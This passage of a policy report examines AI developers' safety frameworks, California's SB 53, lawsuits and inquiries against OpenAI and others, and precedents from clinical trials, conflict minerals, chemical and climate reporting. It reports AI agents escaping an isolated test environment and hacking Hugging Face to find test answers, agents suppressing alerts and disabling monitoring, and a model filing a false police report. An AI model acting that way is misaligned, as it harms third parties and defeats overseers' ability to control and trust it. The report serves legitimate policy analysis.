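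SaferAI also found that on 24 of its 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. Smaller developers may have good ideas, but companies can also promise strict measures for dangerous models more easily when they are unlikely to build one soon.

### Scores before and after a duty took force

AI developers have no binding duty to share risk-mitigation research, so nobody has scored the same developers on sharing before and after such a duty took effect. The closest comparisons concern safety frameworks, which California made compulsory for large developers in January 2026.

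The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, a month before the law took effect. The institute collected evidence for the July 2026 edition until 3 June. Both editions have a safety frameworks domain with four indicators, and eight companies appear in both.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B– |
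| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C– |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D– | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D– |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

Among the five American companies, two improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Their average barely changed, going from 1.90 to 1.94 grade points. The last three companies in the table are Chinese and have no published framework, but one of them also improved. The institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The law may therefore have led companies to write longer documents without making much stronger commitments.

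The grades are too rough to settle the matter. If five experts graded a domain and one of them changed a B to a D, the average would fall by 0.4, more than the difference between a C+ and a C. One expert was new in July. The experts also received a summary of the American state laws for the first time, which may have raised their expectations. California enacted its law in September 2025, so companies may have started improving their frameworks before the December grades.

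Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Seven of the eight companies scored lower overall than in December, though the top three fell by less than 0.1 and the institute had added two indicators on harms and military use. In Existential Safety, the domain that includes published research, Anthropic and OpenAI each rose from a D to a D+, although no law required them to improve.

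*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a more precise measure by comparing successive versions of companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed and in which direction. Google DeepMind, for instance, first set one threshold at doubling the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024, then replaced this with a vaguer reference to "historical rates". Its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

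Across eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the important changes failed this test. About half of those failures were partial, because the company named the general topic but not the actual change. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. The share of changes that failed was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after, even though California has required developers since then to publish a justification for material changes.

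Most companies in the later group are not in the earlier one, but Zhu's data include two companies with a revision both before and after the date.

| Company and revision | California's law in force | Important changes the company's account left unclear | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | No | 56% of 79 | 82% |
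| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Yes | 67% of 86 | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | No | 75% of 32 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Yes | 48% of 27 | 38% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions. Two pairs cannot show the law's effect, especially since Anthropic's version 3.0 was a major rewrite and Google DeepMind's 3.1 was a smaller update. Zhu left five other Anthropic revisions out of these rates because Anthropic published marked-up versions showing every edit. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, and no second person coded them independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed about whether an account was clear or only partly clear, but the overall rates changed by only a few points.

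*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, includes scores for 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. The average score was 64%. The highest was 90%, for Apertus 70B, whose Swiss developers designed it with the Act in mind. This suggests that developers can do much better when they plan for the rules from the start. But *MÖVE* did not repeat the scoring over time, and several of the models near the top, such as Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

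In one case, Stelling and colleagues scored a company twice on sharing information with outside bodies, though it came under no new duty between the two scores. When xAI revised its draft framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in several places, including a promise to notify law enforcement, so they lowered its score.

The small change in scores is not very surprising. The state laws largely followed existing industry practice, as CSIS found, so most large developers had little new to do. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

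Zhu proposes that developers list every important change to a commitment and state whether each change strengthens or weakens it. Outsiders could then score revisions without comparing two long documents line by line, and would notice if a company dropped a promise to share information with its rivals.

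## Case reports: breaches, withdrawn promises and first enforcement

In its first year in force, SB 53 has led to several public accusations against OpenAI, but California does not appear to have fined anyone under it. When the state sued the company in November 2026, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own system for classifying risks, that rating calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

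The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. If Midas was right, OpenAI had broken its own published framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI called this a misreading (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards applied only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before releasing the model.

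The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any result since. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards, this time for models used inside the company, but that doesn't settle who was right in February.

A duty to share research could have helped with the factual question, though it would not have decided what the framework meant. If OpenAI had been obliged to give other developers its tests for long-range autonomy, those developers could have tried them on their own models and reported how well the tests worked.

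### Missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Code. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
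|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | Meeting baseline legal requirements |
| Published results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No risk tiers |
| Loss of control | Not assessed, according to Midas | One of the four categories |

In September, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tiers in the company's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular laws.

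The newer framework gives OpenAI some leeway because it commits the company to using risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. However, OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates how severe and how likely a loss of control would be, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If OpenAI has published no assessment of loss-of-control risk for these models, that omission is harder to defend than the missing tier labels.

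Three violations at the maximum fine would cost OpenAI $3 million, but someone has to notice a violation first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Midas made its case by comparing public documents, which it could do because the framework listed the tiers to look for. It could not have found a withheld safeguard this way, even if OpenAI had been required to share research.

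The same omission could matter in Europe. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but it appears not to have announced any fines by early December. Its AI Office receives full Model Reports in confidence, so it may have seen a loss-of-control assessment that Midas could not find. It may also be pressing companies privately. Four months without a public fine is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are complying or whether the Commission is willing to enforce the rules.

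### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's figures in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

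California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

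In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, likewise recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though the recommendation would add to those companies' duties.

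Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without SB 53. He announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

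OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. It may have concealed the others, but it may also have considered some too minor to publish or still been investigating them.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesman said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

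The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public, the penalty would be at least $265,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation could lead to a far larger sum. Bonta has also asked for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order requiring the company to change how it works, either of which could matter more than the penalties.

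A sharing duty could not have made OpenAI report an escape it had not noticed, but it could have made the company share the design of the more isolated test environments it said it was building afterwards. Other developers could have used that design. For instance, an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five developers in November. The groups also describe several companies investigating hundreds and then thousands of such events. Bonta's allegations remain unproven, and a suit against one company cannot show how many failures others have not disclosed.

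### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

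Individual states have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks posed by ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users by the time California filed its own case.

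Unlike SB 53, consumer law applies regardless of how much computing power a company used to train a model. But a developer that kept all its safeguards secret, and was honest about it, would probably not break it. If developers had been required to share research, the FTC would have had more documents to compare with their public claims, though it might have opened the same inquiry. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, so the inquiry does not yet show that either company deceived anyone.

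### Safety research as evidence in court

In the state's case against OpenAI, Bonta cited two of the company's own publications as signs that it was developing dangerous models. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could learn from both findings.

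The four advocacy groups went further and cited warnings from all five companies they sued. These included a Google DeepMind paper on the severe harms that very capable AI could cause, although much of that paper is about how to prevent them. The groups also cited Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". They argue that the warnings are correct and that the companies carried on anyway.

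These suits make the earlier concern about admissions much less hypothetical, because a company lawyer can now point to research findings that turned up in a complaint within weeks. Keeping quiet is also risky. Bonta accuses OpenAI of offering false reassurance and too little transparency, and a company that has published a clear warning is harder to accuse of hiding the danger. American law also requires companies selling shares to disclose major risks, and Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

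So far, there is little direct evidence that companies have published less because of legal exposure. OpenAI released both of the findings that Bonta cited after receiving his September subpoena, which suggests that an investigation alone did not stop it from publishing. The lawsuit came later, and too few weeks have passed to see its effect. A researcher could test for an effect by comparing OpenAI's safety papers from the year before the suit with those from the year after, including how many give failure rates. Papers from developers that the state did not sue would help separate the suit's effect from wider changes in the industry, but the advocacy groups have sued most of the obvious candidates.

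In the clearest case of resistance to disclosure, xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires companies to reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A law requiring companies to share safeguards could face a similar suit.

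### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and replaces the unilateral commitment with a promise of regular public reports on risk.

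In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision among its reasons. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the critics object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

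Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate gives some support to Anthropic's view that one company can achieve little by pausing alone. The critics can reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

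SB 53 would not have held Anthropic to the old promise, because it lets developers change their frameworks if they publish a justification. A duty to share research would not have required it to pause either, but might have weakened the reason for dropping the commitment. If a company that paused had to share each new safeguard with its rivals once it was finished, the pause would make the rivals' models safer too. One reversal is weak evidence of how often developers break their promises, because kept promises are rarely reported.

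### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

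The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

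Outsiders do not know exactly what information was shared. It could have been a test result that METR needed, or details that the company had good reason to protect, so they can't tell whether OpenAI punished useful sharing or dealt with a real breach of confidence. But the case shows that a personnel decision can stop organizations from sharing research, and such a decision would not appear in a HAIP report or a safety framework.

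SB 53 gives such employees some protection, and a California Assembly analysis lists whistleblower protections among its main provisions. The statute covers staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The permitted recipients do not include outside evaluators or engineers at other developers. A researcher who told METR that a safeguard had failed would probably have to find protection in some other law, and would be much safer telling the attorney general.

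If the law had required developers to share safety research with evaluators, the three would have had a stronger argument that these conversations were part of their work. They might still have lost their jobs, because OpenAI could have complied while controlling which employees spoke to METR and what they handed over. To prevent such dismissals, legislators would have to protect individual researchers who pass on findings that the company was obliged to share.

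## What happened when other industries' voluntary guidance became compulsory

The laws that make AI developers disclose information are less than two years old, so nobody yet knows how companies will behave once these duties become routine. Four other industries have a longer record of voluntary guidance gaining legal or commercial force, and in each, researchers or auditors measured what companies did before or after the change.

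| Case | Voluntary starting point | What gave it force | What companies must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Journal editors' policy, announced in 2004 | US law of 2007 and rule of 2017 | Results of each trial, to everyone |
| Minerals from conflict areas | OECD guidance | US rule of 2012, EU regulation of 2017 | An account of where their minerals come from |
| Chemical plants | Responsible Care, 1989 | Outside certification, from the mid-2000s | Evidence of a management system |
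| Climate reporting | Recommendations of 2017 | British and New Zealand rules | Their climate risks, plans and emissions |

Only the trial law makes companies share research findings with everyone, including their competitors. The other three, like the AI laws, mainly concern companies' own conduct.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies used to choose which of their trial results to publish. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, *Beyond Trial Registration*, 2005). US law already required companies to register some trials, but many did not comply fully.

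Medical journals acted on trial registration before Congress did. In September 2004, a group of leading editors announced that they would publish new trials only if the organizers had entered them in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The editors had no legal power, but drug companies had reason to comply because they want their results in journals that doctors trust. AI developers need journals less, because they can announce results on their own websites.

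The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a requirement that sponsors, the companies or institutions in charge of a trial, post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. They can get more time if regulators have not yet approved the product. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a detailed rule took effect in January 2017.

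In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial that was clearly due to report under the new rule by 16 September 2019.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trials reported on time had stopped rising by July 2018. It was lowest, at 31%, for trials run by the US government. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. Leading AI developers are large companies with many lawyers, so on this evidence they would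 probably meet deadlines more often than the average sponsor.

Other people can use the results that sponsors post. DeVito and colleagues did not grade the contents, but they cite earlier research that found the entries generally good and in many respects more complete than journal articles. Formal compliance therefore comes close to substantive compliance here, because the table of results is itself what other researchers need. The main failure is that many sponsors file late or not at all.

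Sponsors may report much less when only guidance applies. In 2015, the World Health Organization called on researchers to publish the methods and results of all trials. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed this as an unambiguous statement that patients and campaigners could cite. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers about 1,630 completed trials, nearly all of them not covered by the American law. By October 2020, about 90% had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and only 26 met the WHO's standard. Comparing this with the 36% in America exaggerates the law's effect, because companies ran many of the American trials and some British results may have appeared elsewhere.

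Journals carry many results that registries lack. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* tracked 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results in a registry for 46% of them but had published articles on 69%. Measuring AI research sharing only by official filings would probably miss papers in the same way.

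### The fines that nobody paid

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor for every day of delay. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a trial one year late could have cost its sponsor $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fine. The agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on the trials that mattered most for public health.

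FDA has become somewhat more active since. It sent 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The next step is a formal notice, possibly followed by a fine. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed eight notices since 2021 and no fines. It listed response letters in six of the eight cases, so formal notices seem to get attention. The agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026).

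The agency's biggest effort so far was a mass reminder, announced on 13 April 2026, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* gives the legal background). The agency calculated that 29.6% of covered studies had not met the reporting requirement, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. If this is comparable with the 36% of 2019, sponsors have improved slightly in almost seven years. A spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* described the letters as "targeted outreach designed to promote voluntary compliance". When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

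Compliance is also low in Europe. DeVito and colleagues cite a 2018 finding of 49.5% compliance with the EU's reporting rules. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that 48% of results were posted within the legal time limit and describes new enforcement measures by the European Medicines Agency. The two figures may be based on different definitions, but neither is evidence that sponsors began to comply simply because the duty had been in force for longer.

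A potential fine of $4.4 million gives a sponsor almost no reason to report if the chance of paying it is close to zero. But nearly two-thirds of the trials in the 2020 study had reported results, so many sponsors must have had other reasons, such as habit, ethics or cautious lawyers. A law on sharing AI research might also produce a good deal of sharing without fines, though the developers that most wanted to keep their findings secret would probably share the least.

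### What a registry could do for AI

Regulators can identify missing trial results because sponsors register the trials first. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 unreported trials without knowing what they had found. AI developers have no such public list of experiments, so a withheld safeguard is hard to detect.

A legislature could require developers to register each major safety test before running it and to post the results by a deadline. This would suit pre-release tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. It would work badly for everyday research, because an engineer may try dozens of small changes to a safeguard in a week, whereas a clinical trial takes years and needs patients. A developer could also run a test privately and register it only after seeing the result.

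The deadline would have to be much shorter than a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had released GPT-6 Astra by September, so under a one-year deadline the results for GPT-5.3-Codex could have arrived after its successor was on sale.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A drug company that publishes its results usually still has a patent on the drug, and the results do not tell rivals how to manufacture it, but an AI developer that explains how its safeguard works may give away everything that made it valuable. The trial law is therefore a better precedent for sharing test results, including those of failed safeguards, than for sharing methods that work. Results from failed safeguards are still useful because they help other developers avoid the same failures.

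### Conflict minerals

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have raised money by selling or taxing tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, metals that manufacturers use in electronics and many other products. In non-binding guidance, the OECD asks companies to investigate their supply chains in five steps, including annual public reports and independent audits at points such as smelters.

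In section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies report on these minerals. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company first asks where its minerals came from. If they may have come from the region, it must normally investigate further, a step called due diligence, using a recognized framework. The SEC named the OECD's guidance as one such framework, and so gave force to an international text by referring to it. American states have used this method only weakly for AI standards.

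The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews a sample of the filings.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that filed | 1,321 in 2014; 1,117 in 2018; 1,005 in 2022 |
| Companies that reported doing due diligence, out of those required to | 94%, in a review of the 2018 filings |
| Companies that could not determine the minerals' origin after due diligence | 53% in 2022; 62% in 2023 |

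FineScale Modeler's *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance* gives the 94% figure, and *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reports the long decline in filings. As the second headline suggests, some of the decline may be due to companies ignoring the rule, but mergers and companies leaving the stock market could also have contributed. In 2023, filings rose for the first time since 2014.

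Formal compliance was thus high among the companies that filed, but more than half of those that investigated still could not say where their minerals came from. GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, which covers the 2022 filings, reports that the results of companies' inquiries had changed little since 2015. A company complies if it investigates and honestly reports that it doesn't know the source. It also complies if it reports that its purchases supported an armed group, because the law requires disclosure but does not punish the purchase.

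The law's wider aim was to reduce violence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven’t Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says* summarizes GAO's conclusion that the rule had not reduced violence in the Congo and had probably not affected it in neighbouring countries. Violence has many causes, so this is a demanding test for a reporting rule. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) also credits the rule with encouraging companies to track minerals from one owner to the next. Smuggling makes gold the hardest mineral to track.

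American enforcement has also weakened. A federal appeals court held that the government could not force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be" conflict-free, because this violated their freedom of speech. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports that companies must still file, but the SEC's relief from some due diligence provisions remains in effect. An AI developer could raise a similar objection to a law that made it describe its own model as unsafe, but it would have a weaker case against having to hand over plain test results.

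The EU's regulation was adopted in 2017 and has applied to importers of the minerals and metals since January 2021. Importers must follow the OECD's steps and give their immediate customers the information they gather, with due regard for business confidentiality. European law therefore kept a duty to share information, but with customers rather than competitors. The AI Act's duty to inform companies that build on a model is much the same.

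AI developers should find it easier to comply in substance than manufacturers, because they have their own research records, while a phone maker depends on what distant suppliers and smugglers choose to reveal. But when the science is immature, a developer can still report that it doesn't know. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure its model's long-range autonomy. If a developer can comply by giving that answer every year, it has little reason to improve the measurement.

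Sharing audits may be one way to cut the cost of compliance. A smelter mixes ore from many mines and sells metal to many buyers, so one audit of the smelter can serve all of those buyers. AI developers could similarly share one good evaluation of a widely used open model or safety filter without revealing anything about their own products.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, made the programme a condition of membership. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

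Two of the ten guiding principles resemble Action 8 of the Hiroshima Code. Companies promised to conduct or support research on the health and environmental effects of their products, and to promote the programme by "sharing experiences and offering assistance to others". The association held thousands of meetings a year, many of them so that members could exchange advice.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the poisonous chemicals each large American plant reports releasing. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

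Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was about 0.045 points, which is fairly small on a scale where year-to-year changes had a standard deviation of 0.4. The total emissions of companies outside the programme fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while the rate for members improved by less than two points.

The companies that joined were also dirtier than average for their sectors. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide careless companies, since outsiders found it harder to tell them from careful ones when both belonged to the same programme. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No member had to let an outsider check its work, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

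The finding that members did worse than non-members is less secure than the finding that membership brought no benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for all stable differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so the test had little power to detect one. Later research that tried to correct for self-selection also found no benefit from membership. In several versions of that analysis, members' plants raised the toxicity of their air pollution per unit of production by 7–9% relative to non-members' plants.

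Comparing members with non-members could also hide a benefit. If members' advice reached the rest of the industry, or the programme drew attention to companies outside it, non-members would improve along with members. King and Lenox mention the second possibility. This problem would be worse for a scheme meant only to share research, because a perfect one would help outsiders as much as members.

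The association later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its response to the research, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From the mid-2000s, members also needed outside certification of their management systems. King and Lenox's data end well before then, so they show how the code performed without certification but can't show whether certification improved it.

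Even a strict audit may not have shown whether a company had cut pollution enough, because the original codes required companies to have procedures and set their own targets but did not specify how far pollution should fall. A certificate for a management system confirms that the procedures exist and that people follow them, so a company can pass by setting itself an easy target and meeting it. Certification of AI developers would have the same problem if the standard required "a process for sharing research" but did not cover what the company had shared.

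The main lesson for AI may be that voluntary programmes are hard to evaluate without data on what companies actually do. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made both members and non-members report their emissions. The scored comparisons of AI companies have no such measure, and mostly compare documents with other documents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did better than other companies on the White House commitments, but members of Responsible Care would probably also have done well if researchers had scored their written policies instead of their emissions.

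### Climate reporting

The G20's Financial Stability Board set up the industry-led Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which in 2017 recommended 11 disclosures covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies could follow as many as they liked, and many chose the easy ones. Only 11% of the companies the task force examined for 2022 reported how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios.

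Britain started with a compromise called "comply or explain". Since 2021, large listed companies have had to say whether they made the recommended disclosures and, if not, why not. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, examined the first 171 annual reports in its *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022).

| Disclosure | Companies stating that they had made it |
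|---|---|
| The board's oversight of climate risk | 98% |
| Processes for managing climate risk | 96% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 89% |
| Targets, and performance against them | 81% |
| Resilience under different climate scenarios | 76% |

These are the companies' own claims. The regulator looked more closely at 31 of the companies and found that disclosures had improved considerably since 2020. In the full group, it also found companies that claimed to have made a disclosure but had written something "very limited in content". The biggest gaps were in the parts that called for numbers.

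New Zealand made reporting compulsory for about 200 large companies, banks, insurers and fund managers from their 2023 financial years. In *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (2025), Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues used a language model to answer nearly 60 yes-or-no questions about each of 845 reports. When they checked ten reports by hand, the model was right more than 91% of the time.

| Part of the report | Average score out of 100, voluntary reports (2015–2022) | Average score, compulsory reports (2023) |
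|---|---|---|
| Governance | 27 | 96 |
| Risk management | 18 | 74 |
| Strategy | 32 | 72 |
| Metrics and targets | 21 | 46 |

Scores were already rising, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect. Gehricke and colleagues estimated from the trend that the average across all questions would have reached about 38 in 2023 without the law. It reached 64, about 26 points higher. This part of the analysis had no comparison group of companies not covered by the law, so something else that happened in 2023 could explain some of the difference.

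Across the four parts, companies quickly described who oversees climate risk but did much worse on measurements, which fits what theory predicts for AI. Many also used first-year exemptions. About 81% left out the expected financial effects of climate change, and 64% left out Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. Many AI safety frameworks similarly describe committees and reviews but lack measurable thresholds.

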